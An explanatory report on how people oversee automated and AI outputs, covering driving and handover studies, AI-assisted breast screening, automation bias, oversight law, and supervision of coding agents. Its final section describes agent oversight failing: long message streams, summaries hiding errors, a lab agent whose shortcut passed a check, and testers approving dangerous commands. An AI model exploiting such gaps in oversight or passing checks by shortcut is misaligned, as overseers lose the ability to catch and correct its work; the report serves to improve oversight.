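The 2020 experiment also found only a loose link between how accurately participants pictured the traffic and how well they decided what to do. In some clips, cars on both sides made braking the only option. Participants correctly chose to brake 107 times, but they then omitted the car on the left from their answers in 24 per cent of those cases and the car on the right in 19 per cent. They may have forgotten these cars while answering, or they may have braked because it seemed safest when they were unsure.

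People who made better decisions judged the cars' speeds more accurately (the correlation between correct decisions and speed errors was −0.43), but they were no better at reproducing the number of cars or their positions. This is only tentative evidence, since it is one of many correlations from 32 people. If the result holds up, knowledge of speeds, which takes longest to form, is also the most useful for deciding what to do.

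In *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou (2024) studied the effect of expecting danger. Before a simulated drive, one group watched videos of automated cars malfunctioning and another watched videos of them handling hazards well. Drivers who had seen malfunctions spread their gaze more widely over the road ahead and to both sides. They also reported higher awareness in drives where the automation made mistakes.

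The group that scanned more widely also drove in fog, while the other group had sunshine, so the weather may explain the wider scanning. The evidence on awareness is even weaker. Participants rated their own awareness every 30 seconds, and the difference between the groups over all the drives was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). In the researchers' statistical model, looking more often at a tablet game was associated with higher ratings, which suggests that the ratings did not closely reflect what people knew about the road.

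Together, these experiments suggest that a general expectation of risk may widen a person's search, while a striking hazard can narrow it when there is little time. A note that a change affects private data might similarly widen the reviewer's search, and a red box around one line might narrow it. Nobody in these experiments reviewed code, and a reviewer has minutes rather than one second, so the narrowing may be much weaker for him.

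### Briefing the person who takes over

In air traffic control, unlike in the cases so far, the person leaving helps the person arriving build the picture. The US Federal Aviation Administration's procedure for relieving a controller has four steps. First, the relieving controller previews the position by reading the status information, watching the traffic and listening to the radio. The outgoing controller then briefs her from a checklist. They explicitly transfer responsibility, so that both know who is in charge. Finally, the outgoing controller reviews the position for anything left out and checks whether the relieving controller needs help.

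When the briefing starts, the relieving controller already has a layout in mind, so she can fit the details into it and notice when the briefing does not match the screen. The procedure makes both controllers responsible for a complete and accurate briefing, so she is expected to ask questions. The procedure is based mainly on operating experience, not on trials comparing it with other ways of briefing.

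The evidence from hospitals is stronger. I-PASS is a programme for handing over patients when doctors change shifts, and the letters of its name stand for the parts of the handover, in order. The example below is invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | Stable now, but could get worse |
| Patient summary | Six-year-old with asthma, admitted this morning, breathing more easily after treatment |
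| Action list | Check her breathing again at 10 p.m. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If she needs more oxygen, call the intensive care team |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions |

Severity comes first, so the incoming doctor knows how carefully to listen before hearing any details. The fourth part gives a projection of what may happen next, which people in the driving experiments took longest to work out unaided. The fifth lets the outgoing doctor check whether the incoming doctor has understood the situation correctly.

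In 2014 Amy Starmer and colleagues reported a trial of I-PASS in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It covered 10,740 admissions to nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada. After the hospitals introduced I-PASS, medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

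The trial compared each hospital before and after the change and had no separate control group, so other improvements could have contributed. Harm that doctors could not have prevented did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that the later patients were less ill. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, observation of handovers with feedback, and a campaign to win staff support. The trial therefore supports I-PASS as a whole, but it did not isolate how much of the benefit came from stating severity first.

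### Returning after an interruption

Someone who returns to a task has an old picture of the situation. Parts of it may now be wrong, but they feel less need than a newcomer to check it.

In the 2000s, Mark St. John and Harvey Smallman compared two ways to help people monitoring aircraft on a naval display catch up after an interruption. An instant replay showed the missed period at high speed. A change log listed the significant changes in a table, which people could use to find the aircraft concerned. The log helped people recover much better than the replay, which did little to help even though it seemed a natural solution.

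Someone watching a replay has to detect every change themselves, at high speed and among many irrelevant movements. The live situation also keeps changing while they watch. With a log, the software has already detected the changes, so the person only has to decide which ones matter. But the log can include only the kinds of change that its designers thought significant.

Preparing for an interruption helps too. In 2003 Gregory Trafton and colleagues found that people resumed a complex computer task faster if a few seconds' warning gave them time to think about what they would do next. A reviewer can do the same by writing "next: check who can read the cache" before he answers a message.

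A developer reviewing what a coding agent did in his absence has a similar choice between a full record of the session and a list of changes, which a later section discusses. For the invoice change, St. John and Smallman's result suggests a list would work better. But from an entry such as "invoice page now uses shared cache", the reviewer learns only what changed, and he still has to work out that the permission check now comes too late.

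### Remote operators and unfamiliar vehicles

Remote assistants of driverless vehicles resemble reviewers more than drivers do. They sit in a control centre and advise a vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot handle, but they do not steer it. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, explain that under German law these interventions must not be time-critical, and the vehicle must be able to put itself in a safe state without help. So even if an assistant has not been watching a vehicle before she opens its case, the vehicle can wait while she works out what is happening.

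Distance makes this harder because the assistant sees only what the vehicle's sensors pick up and the network transmits. Sensing and transmission can each add delay or distortion. Schrank and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people with only a video feed did poorly at orienting themselves and identifying objects.

The researchers tested a prototype workstation with 34 people who had the engineering qualifications that German law requires. In one simulated case, a vehicle had stopped for a puddle because the buildings reflected in it confused the software. In the others, the vehicle faced a blocked lane or needed a new route. Schrank and colleagues concluded that participants gained enough situation awareness and resolved the cases quickly, even when they also had to do a memory task.

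These were routine cases, and participants rated their own awareness, so the experiment mainly shows that the work is feasible when the problem is simple. A person can recognise a puddle from its gist. The invoice change is harder because its gist is that of a competent change that makes a page faster. A reviewer who stopped at that first impression would do badly on caching changes like this one.

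### An opening screen for a reviewer

An organisation could use these findings to design the first screen its reviewer sees when he opens the invoice change. Every row below is an inference, because none of the researchers tested people who review finished work. The last column gives the field each inference comes from and the main reason it might fail.

| Element, in order | What the screen shows | Finding behind it | Inference from |
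|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and reason | "High: affects who can open private invoices. Sent to you because it changes how the page fetches them." | I-PASS states severity first, and the Department for Transport recommends clearer details about a takeover request | Medicine and driving: the I-PASS trial did not test severity on its own |
| Layout | A diagram of the steps between a customer's request and the invoice, with the new step marked | In the 2017 clips, people grasped the layout before the details | Driving: code has no physical layout, so somebody has to choose what to draw |
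| Changes | "Added: shared cache. Not changed: permission code, tests." | A change log helped people catch up better than a replay | Naval monitoring: those users already knew the earlier situation |
| What happens next | "On release, 10,000 customers will use this page. Undoing the change takes 20 minutes." | Speed judgements were the slowest to improve, and I-PASS includes contingency plans | Driving and medicine: the effects of a software change are often unknown |
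| Surroundings | Links to the permission code and the tests, with a note that each test uses one customer | With a hazard ahead, fewer people looked in the mirror during one-second clips | Driving: a reviewer has far more than one second |
| Reviewer's own summary | A box in which he writes who will be able to open an invoice, and why | In I-PASS the receiver repeats the main points, and drivers often act before they understand | Medicine: a doctor hears the summary and can correct it, but a text box cannot |

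The screen has to save more time than it takes to use. The reviewer in the running example has time for 96 five-minute checks, while the flag with a 90 per cent hit rate marks 108 outputs, including 9 of the 10 bad ones. Suppose he spends the first minute of each check working out what the output is about, and the screen cuts this to 20 seconds. He could then do 110 checks, enough to cover every flagged output, and would find 9 bad outputs a day instead of 8. But if he also had to write his own summary, and this took 40 seconds, he would save no time. It may therefore make sense to require the summary only for high-severity changes.

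Whoever writes the screen also influences what the reviewer looks for. In a hospital, the outgoing doctor has examined the patient and is responsible for the handover. If the AI system that wrote the invoice change also writes the screen, a mistake in how it handled the cache may appear in both the change and the screen. To avoid depending on the AI system's account of its own work, the organisation could take the severity line from its own list of files that handle private data, and draw the diagram by recording what the program does when someone requests an invoice.

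To test whether the screen works, an organisation could plant faults in some changes and show reviewers the screen for a random half of them. If reviewers normally catch 70 per cent of such faults and the screen raises this to 80, the organisation would need about 290 planted faults in each half for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It should include faults that the screen does not point to, since a screen that helps reviewers find the expected problems could make them less likely to look for others.

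## Checking AI outputs one case at a time, from the 2010s

Reviewers often see the AI system's answer as soon as they open a case. For example, a radiologist opens a scan on which software has circled a suspicious spot, and a caseworker opens a file that begins with a risk score. Because they see the answer before forming their own view, they don't find out what they would have thought without it.

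Case review also differs from plant monitoring in other ways. The case doesn't change while the reviewer reads it, so he has no trend to follow. Each case is new, so understanding the last one helps him little with the next. A plant operator who overlooks a rising tank level may notice it a minute later, but a reviewer who approves a faulty change may never see it again, so he gets little feedback on his misses.

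Seeing an AI's answer before judging a case can show reviewers where to look, but it can also lead them to rely on the answer instead of examining the case themselves. Breast screening offers some of the best evidence of both effects, because later diagnoses reveal many of the wrong decisions.

### The Swedish mammography trial

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), although fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether a risk score could identify which scans need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. MASAI is the fullest test so far of using a risk score to direct attention, because it took place in ordinary practice and followed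 the women for two years.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the software rated each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The table gives results from the AI-supported half of the first 80,000 women.

| AI risk score | Share of scans | Radiologists | Cancers found per 1,000 scans |
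|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 76% | One | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 16% | One | 4.7 |
| 10 | 7% | Two | 72.3 |

The radiologists could see the score in their worklist. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists read the images before switching these marks on. The software labelled roughly the top 1 per cent of scans "extra high risk", and this group contained 56 per cent of the cancers that screening found. Radiologists were instructed to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was obviously false.

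Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported the workload and the cancers found in the whole trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, published in The Lancet that January. These results cover interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

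| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate (medical "sensitivity") | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

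Radiologists with AI support did 44 per cent fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20 per cent more interval cancers if the workload fell. There were 12 per cent fewer with AI support (95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more). The trial met its safety standard, but it did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

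The higher hit rate needs careful reading for the same reason. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would probably have found many of the other 65, in which case those women were diagnosed earlier. Some may have been growths that would never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could show how many of each there were.

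The researchers counted the readings saved but did not measure the time saved. If a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, reading the lowest-scoring group took about 100 hours per cancer found, while reading the highest-scoring group, even twice, took about half an hour per cancer found. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial did not test letting the software clear the lowest-scoring group alone, which a health service might be tempted to do.

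Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the score to bias them deliberately. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so the researchers hoped that a high score would make radiologists search more thoroughly and a low one would reduce false alarms. This requires cancer to be much more common among scans with high scores. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe, who led the experiments on rare targets, pointed out that removing half of the scans would only raise the share with cancer from about 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. Among the Swedish scans that scored 10, screening found cancer in one in 14, or about 7 per cent. But the trial tested the score, the marks and the second reader together, so its results do not isolate the effect of the intended bias.

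Radiologists recalled only 39 per cent of the women the AI labelled "extra high risk", even though their instructions favoured recall. Recalling more of them would have increased false alarms. All but a few of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and all worked with the same AI system, so a clinic with newer staff or different software might get different results.

If the code reviewer had an equally good score, the top 72 of his 1,000 outputs would contain about 8.5 of the 10 bad ones, and he could check all 72 in six hours. This estimate is slightly generous because it is based only on cancers that radiologists found. It also assumes that faults in code are as easy to rank as suspicious spots in X-rays, which nobody has shown.

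### When wrong suggestions mislead experts

The trial measured the overall effect of AI support, including its mistakes. Laboratory studies show the effect of individual mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and gave them suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

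| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The comparison uses different scans, so it does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same scans unaided. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have led them to trust the system more than it deserved. Even so, the gap is large, and long experience reduced but did not eliminate it.

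Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from Britain's national screening programme interpret 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with commercial AI software. For cancers that the software failed to mark, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the software. Skitka's students also made such omission errors when their aid gave no prompt.

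Surprisingly, the software's false alarms seemed to help. On healthy scans that the software had wrongly marked, the share of correct decisions rose from 21 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy scan that six of the ten readers recalled unaided and only two recalled with AI, although it carried three marks. The marks' low suspicion scores, at most 35 out of 100, may have reassured the readers. A stricter threshold for recall would also produce more misses and fewer false alarms. Every reader did the unaided round first, so familiarity with the cases or the test could have contributed too.

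Eye-tracking showed that readers looked around slightly less when the software had missed a cancer (0.44 fixations a second, against 0.47 unaided). This difference is probably too small to explain a fall of 32 percentage points in the hit rate. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it, as some people did in the diagnostic-aid experiments by Manzey's group. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* reports another eye-tracking study, in which 12 radiologists were more accurate with AI and spent more time on areas that contained real lesions. A tool that helps readers look in the right place when it is correct can therefore also draw their attention away from that place when it is wrong.

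These results are compatible with the Swedish trial because laboratory studies deliberately include many AI errors. Software missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the British test, or 35 per cent. If the readers' hit rate falls by 32 points on the cancers the software misses, AI support has to raise it by 17 points on the other cancers to offset the loss. If the software misses only 10 per cent of cancers, a rise of 3.6 points on the rest is enough. An organisation can therefore benefit from an aid that badly misleads its staff on the cases it gets wrong, provided those cases are few and no more harmful than the others.

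Experience protected readers better in a small study of brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers responded when AI marked an arterial bulge that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Experts may catch false marks more easily than missing ones, because a mark gives them a specific claim to check.

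### Child-welfare screeners and the faulty score

Caseworkers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, resisted many wrong risk scores in real decisions. They answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 for each case, calculated from public records, that predicted whether a child would be removed from home or reported again. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation.

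The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong data into some of the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study errors that no researcher could ethically have introduced. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

Workers investigated 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those that should not have had the label. They did better with scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60 per cent of those whose real score was higher and around 30 per cent of the others. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the underrated families workers referred, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. This suggests workers had recognised real need and were not just ignoring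 the score.

Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high, where a clear difference appeared only in the highest range. A commission error here means investigating a family unnecessarily. The label and the need for approval may have discouraged workers from overriding high scores, or they may have thought an unnecessary visit did less harm than a missed case. Most of the scoring errors were also small, so some wrongly labelled families were still at fairly high risk.

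De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers caught so many errors because they could hear the caller and look up the family's original records, which did not contain the fault, and because they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The study looked back at past decisions, so it cannot show which of these mattered most. Workers who learn the job with the score might do worse. The study also defines an error as a departure from the score the model should have produced, although that score could itself be wrong about a child.

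The radiologists in the British study had a harder task because they looked at the same images as the software and had nothing else to compare them with. As with alarms, a person's check adds most when it uses evidence the machine did not have.

### People and AI compared with either alone

These studies show that a person can correct an AI system's errors, add to them, or do both. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

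The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, while the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. In another task in the same study, people identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, while the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well can also tell when to distrust the AI. People who can hardly recognise a fake review have little basis for deciding when to overrule it.

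Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated this analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller number of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI still did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

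Neither average shows that human review is pointless, because most experiments count every error equally, while oversight exists mainly to prevent the most harmful ones. But given these results, an organisation should not assume that a less accurate person will improve a more accurate system merely by making the final decision.

The 2024 analysis found no significant effect from either explanations or displays of the AI's confidence. In the 2026 analysis, people's improvement over working alone was larger when the AI gave explanations. This does not necessarily mean that they caught more of its errors. If the AI is usually right, people who follow it more often because of its explanations will score higher, even if they also follow it when it is wrong.

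### Explanations that make checking cheaper

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations often disappoint because they help only as far as they let a person verify the AI system's answer. Suppose a system says that a maze has a route from entrance to exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the system or solve the maze. If the system draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much faster than finding a route.

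Most explanations that researchers have tested do not let people verify the system's answer. They show which words or data most influenced the answer, which may be accurate without showing whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld list 29 experimental tasks. In the five where explanations allowed verification, people with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. In the other 24, this happened only three times, and in those cases they did just as well without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. A stronger test would have other people classify the explanations before seeing any results.

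An explanation lets a reviewer check more outputs only if it shortens the check. Suppose a proper check takes five minutes, so he can do 96 in an eight-hour day. If he also spends a minute reading an explanation and the check still takes five, he can do only 80. If the explanation convinces him to skip the check, he will work much faster, but he will be trusting the system. An explanation that cuts the whole check to one minute lets him do 480. Shorter checks are also worthwhile at lower fault rates. When a missed fault takes ten hours to repair, a five-minute check saves time on average only if more than about 0.8 per cent of outputs are bad, but a one-minute check does so above about 0.2 per cent.

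For the invoice change, an AI system might write, "The cache makes the page faster, and permissions still apply." The reviewer would have to read the code to check this. If the system instead supplies a test in which two customers request the same invoice, he can run it and see one customer open the other's invoice. He still has to check that the test uses two different customers, and a pass would rule out only this leak.

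*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to verify. On this account, automation bias is partly a response to the effort of checking, which reminders to be careful do not reduce.

### What language-model explanations do

Language models can produce a fluent explanation for any answer, right or wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how these explanations affect reliance with 308 people answering factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. People can check a source, and they can notice a contradiction even if they don't know the subject.

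Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not check an AI system's answers. They gave high-school graduates university-entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too hard for them, along with the system's answers, half of which were wrong. Each person saw one of five kinds of output. The figures below for wrong answers are calculated from other figures the researchers report.

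| Shown to participants | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Model's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments for and against an answer helped people judge whether it was right. Their figures do not support this, because people who saw the full reasoning text made just as many correct judgements. Signal detection sensitivity (d′) was between 0.5 and 0.6 in both groups. The groups differed mainly in their thresholds, since arguments on both sides made people more willing to reject an answer. That is valuable when a wrong answer does serious harm, but it does not make people better at telling right answers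 from wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so even the differences from the answer-only group could be due to chance.

Experts might get more from an explanation because they can check its steps against what they know. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4, a model released in 2023, were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A diagnosis alone raised accuracy by 5 points and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

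Spitzer and colleagues attribute the benefit to radiologists identifying errors in the reasoning. But asking the model to reason step by step also changed its answers. It was right in 80 per cent of cases with reasoning and 75 per cent with a bare diagnosis, while the first item on the list was right in 65 per cent. In cases where every format was equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. Radiologists also followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30 per cent) as with a bare diagnosis (25 to 31 per cent). More accurate advice may therefore explain much of the benefit.

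The ranked list did worst on this measure. Radiologists followed its first suggestion in 63 to 80 per cent of cases where it was wrong. The list offered alternatives, but it gave a short justification for each and no argument against any of them. A reviewer who wants a second opinion from an AI system should probably ask what is wrong with an answer rather than ask for alternatives.

### Uncertainty, answering first and transparency

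A confidence display shows how likely an answer is to be right. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which such displays helped people trust the AI to the right degree but did not improve their decisions. An example shows why. If an AI system reports 95 per cent confidence in each of 100 outputs, and that figure is accurate, the reviewer knows that about five are wrong, but the display does not help the reviewer find them.

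A system's confidence score is more useful for choosing which outputs to examine. The Swedish trial used its score mainly to decide how many radiologists would read each scan. A software team could similarly send the code changes with the lowest confidence scores to two reviewers. Like the graded alarms in the chemical-plant experiments, this saves attention but doesn't make anyone better at judging a single case. It fails when the system gives a wrong output a high confidence score, as could easily happen with the invoice cache.

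Another approach is to have the person answer before seeing the AI's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide first and could then revise, while others had to wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. These procedures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. People disliked the procedures that worked best, so an organisation that let its staff choose the procedure might lose the benefit.

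Answering before seeing the AI's output can also anchor people to their first answer. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this procedure with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Contrary to a common objection, the procedure did not make them slower overall.

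Answering first is therefore most useful when the person is good at the task and wrong approvals do more harm than wrong rejections. The Swedish radiologists did this only partly, since they read each scan before turning on the marks but could already see its score. The code reviewer would have to solve the problem himself to do it fully. He could instead write down beforehand what would make a change to the invoice page unsafe, which takes a minute and gives him something to look for.

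In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed that agent transparency displays should give an automated agent's supervisor three kinds of information, modelled on Endsley's levels of situation awareness: what the agent is doing and why, its reasoning, and what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is. In a 2016 experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, people choosing between an agent's plans for unmanned vehicles made better choices as the display added more of this information, with no measured rise in workload.

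These operators could check the agent's displayed reasoning against facts about the mission. In a similar display for the invoice change, the reviewer might read that the cache returns invoices "to any customer who requests them", and could spot the fault from that sentence alone. But the sentence would appear only if the AI system had represented its own change accurately.

### Green's case against oversight rules

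Many laws respond to faulty algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some forbid solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. Green argued that all three assume people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that the evidence contradicts this assumption.

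Green's second argument, a political one, is that an agency that wants to use a questionable algorithm can answer its critics by promising that a person will make the final decision. The promise makes the algorithm acceptable but does not improve it. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the caseworker who approved the output, although the agency chose the tool and the vendor built it. Green concluded that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems that governments should not use at all.

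He proposed to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case, and a democratic body would have to approve it.

The child-welfare study partly answers the first argument, since experienced workers corrected many wrong scores. It does not justify a general rule, because lawmakers cannot assume that other overseers will have the advantages these workers had, including independent records and years of practice without the tool. Nor does it answer the second argument, because even an overseer who catches most errors can make a bad system look respectable.

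In reply, other scholars have tried to specify when oversight works. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepted in 2023 that overseers are often unreliable and may have bad incentives. He argued that institutions should be designed around distrust of overseers, for example by justifying decisions openly and dividing decisions among several people. In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues set out the conditions for effective oversight that the Dagstuhl report also lists, such as the power to change what happens. Gaube and colleagues concede that some oversight may not be humanly possible, and that a badly designed role gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They would add layers above the individual reviewer, including compliance officers who can demand retraining.

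Green and those who defend oversight agree that a nominal overseer is worthless, and both want evidence. When an overseer keeps missing errors, the defenders would first redesign the job, while Green would also ask whether the system should be in use. His position is stronger where the prediction is doubtful or the public has not accepted the system's purpose, because a better-designed review cannot fix either problem. Where the purpose is uncontroversial, as in breast screening, the Swedish trial shows that researchers can get the evidence he demands. It tested radiologists and software together before anyone had to rely on the combination.

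### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the best-known oversight rule, applies to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or to assess creditworthiness. An overseer must be able to understand the system, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret the system's output correctly, decide not to use it, override or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

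These duties were due to start in August 2026 but were postponed. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. An ordinary code-writing assistant is not on the Act's high-risk list, so a company reviewing the invoice change would generally not have to follow Article 14.

The rule avoids some of the weaknesses Green criticised. It puts duties on the company that builds the system and names automation bias. But being aware of a bias is weak protection, since teaching Skitka's students about it reduced only their commission errors. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, so a company could provide the required controls and training without ever learning that its reviewers miss most faults.

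Its most specific requirement covers systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. This differs from the Swedish programme's standard double reading, in which the second radiologist could see what the first had decided. Two people who both start from the software's match may also repeat its mistake, so a second check is most useful when the second person forms a judgement before seeing the software's score or the first person's answer.

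## Supervising AI agents, 2025 and 2026

A person verifying a face match has one output to judge. The overseer of an AI agent has much more to check, because the agent is given a goal, works out the steps and carries them out itself with tools such as a file editor and a command line. Suppose an agent wrote the invoice change, and had read files, run commands and installed a caching package before the reviewer saw any code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that developers have to check both the agent's code and the actions it takes along the way, whose effects may never appear in the code. For example, the finished change would look the same if the agent had also deleted a colleague's test data.

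### What the overseer sees

An overseer may see a plan before an agent starts. While the agent works, the overseer can see a stream of its actions, often mixed with the agent's comments on them. The agent may also stop at a permission prompt, where the overseer allows or refuses one action. At the end, the overseer can see the result, usually with the agent's own summary.

The stream of agents' messages is often too long to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five cooperating agents had to identify the westernmost and easternmost American cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

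Summaries are quicker to read, but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) concludes that a summary of the main steps can hide mistakes in how the agent carried them out, while a list detailed enough to show those mistakes overwhelms the reader. The paper also tested an interface designed to help people find errors. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports that the interface improved people's confidence more than their accuracy.

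A correct result can also hide an error. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory where an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged across the group. Its answer fell within the permitted margin, so it passed the laboratory's check. When the scientists examined the agent's steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the group, and that fly happened to move at about the average speed. With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer.

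In another task, an agent classified leg movements. The laboratory's lead researcher checked this work by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If the two lines did not alternate, something had gone wrong before the classification began. This check takes seconds and does not require reading the agent's messages, but it works only because he knows how flies walk. It would also miss an error that shifted every label by one video frame.

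Unlike all these records, a permission prompt reaches the overseer before the action happens, but this is an advantage only if the overseer reads it.

### The Anthropic experiment

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August an automated classifier would take over these approvals for most individual and team subscribers who had not chosen another setting. The classifier is meant to block commands that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. The article also reported an experiment comparing the classifier with people.

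The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm. The classifier evaluated the same commands.

| Outcome for the 1,053 dangerous commands | Number | Share |
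|---|---|---|
| Testers stopped it | 143 | 13.6% |
| Classifier stopped it | 937 | 89% |
| Only the tester stopped it | 6 | 0.6% |
| Only the classifier stopped it | 800 | 76% |
| Neither stopped it | 110 | 10% |

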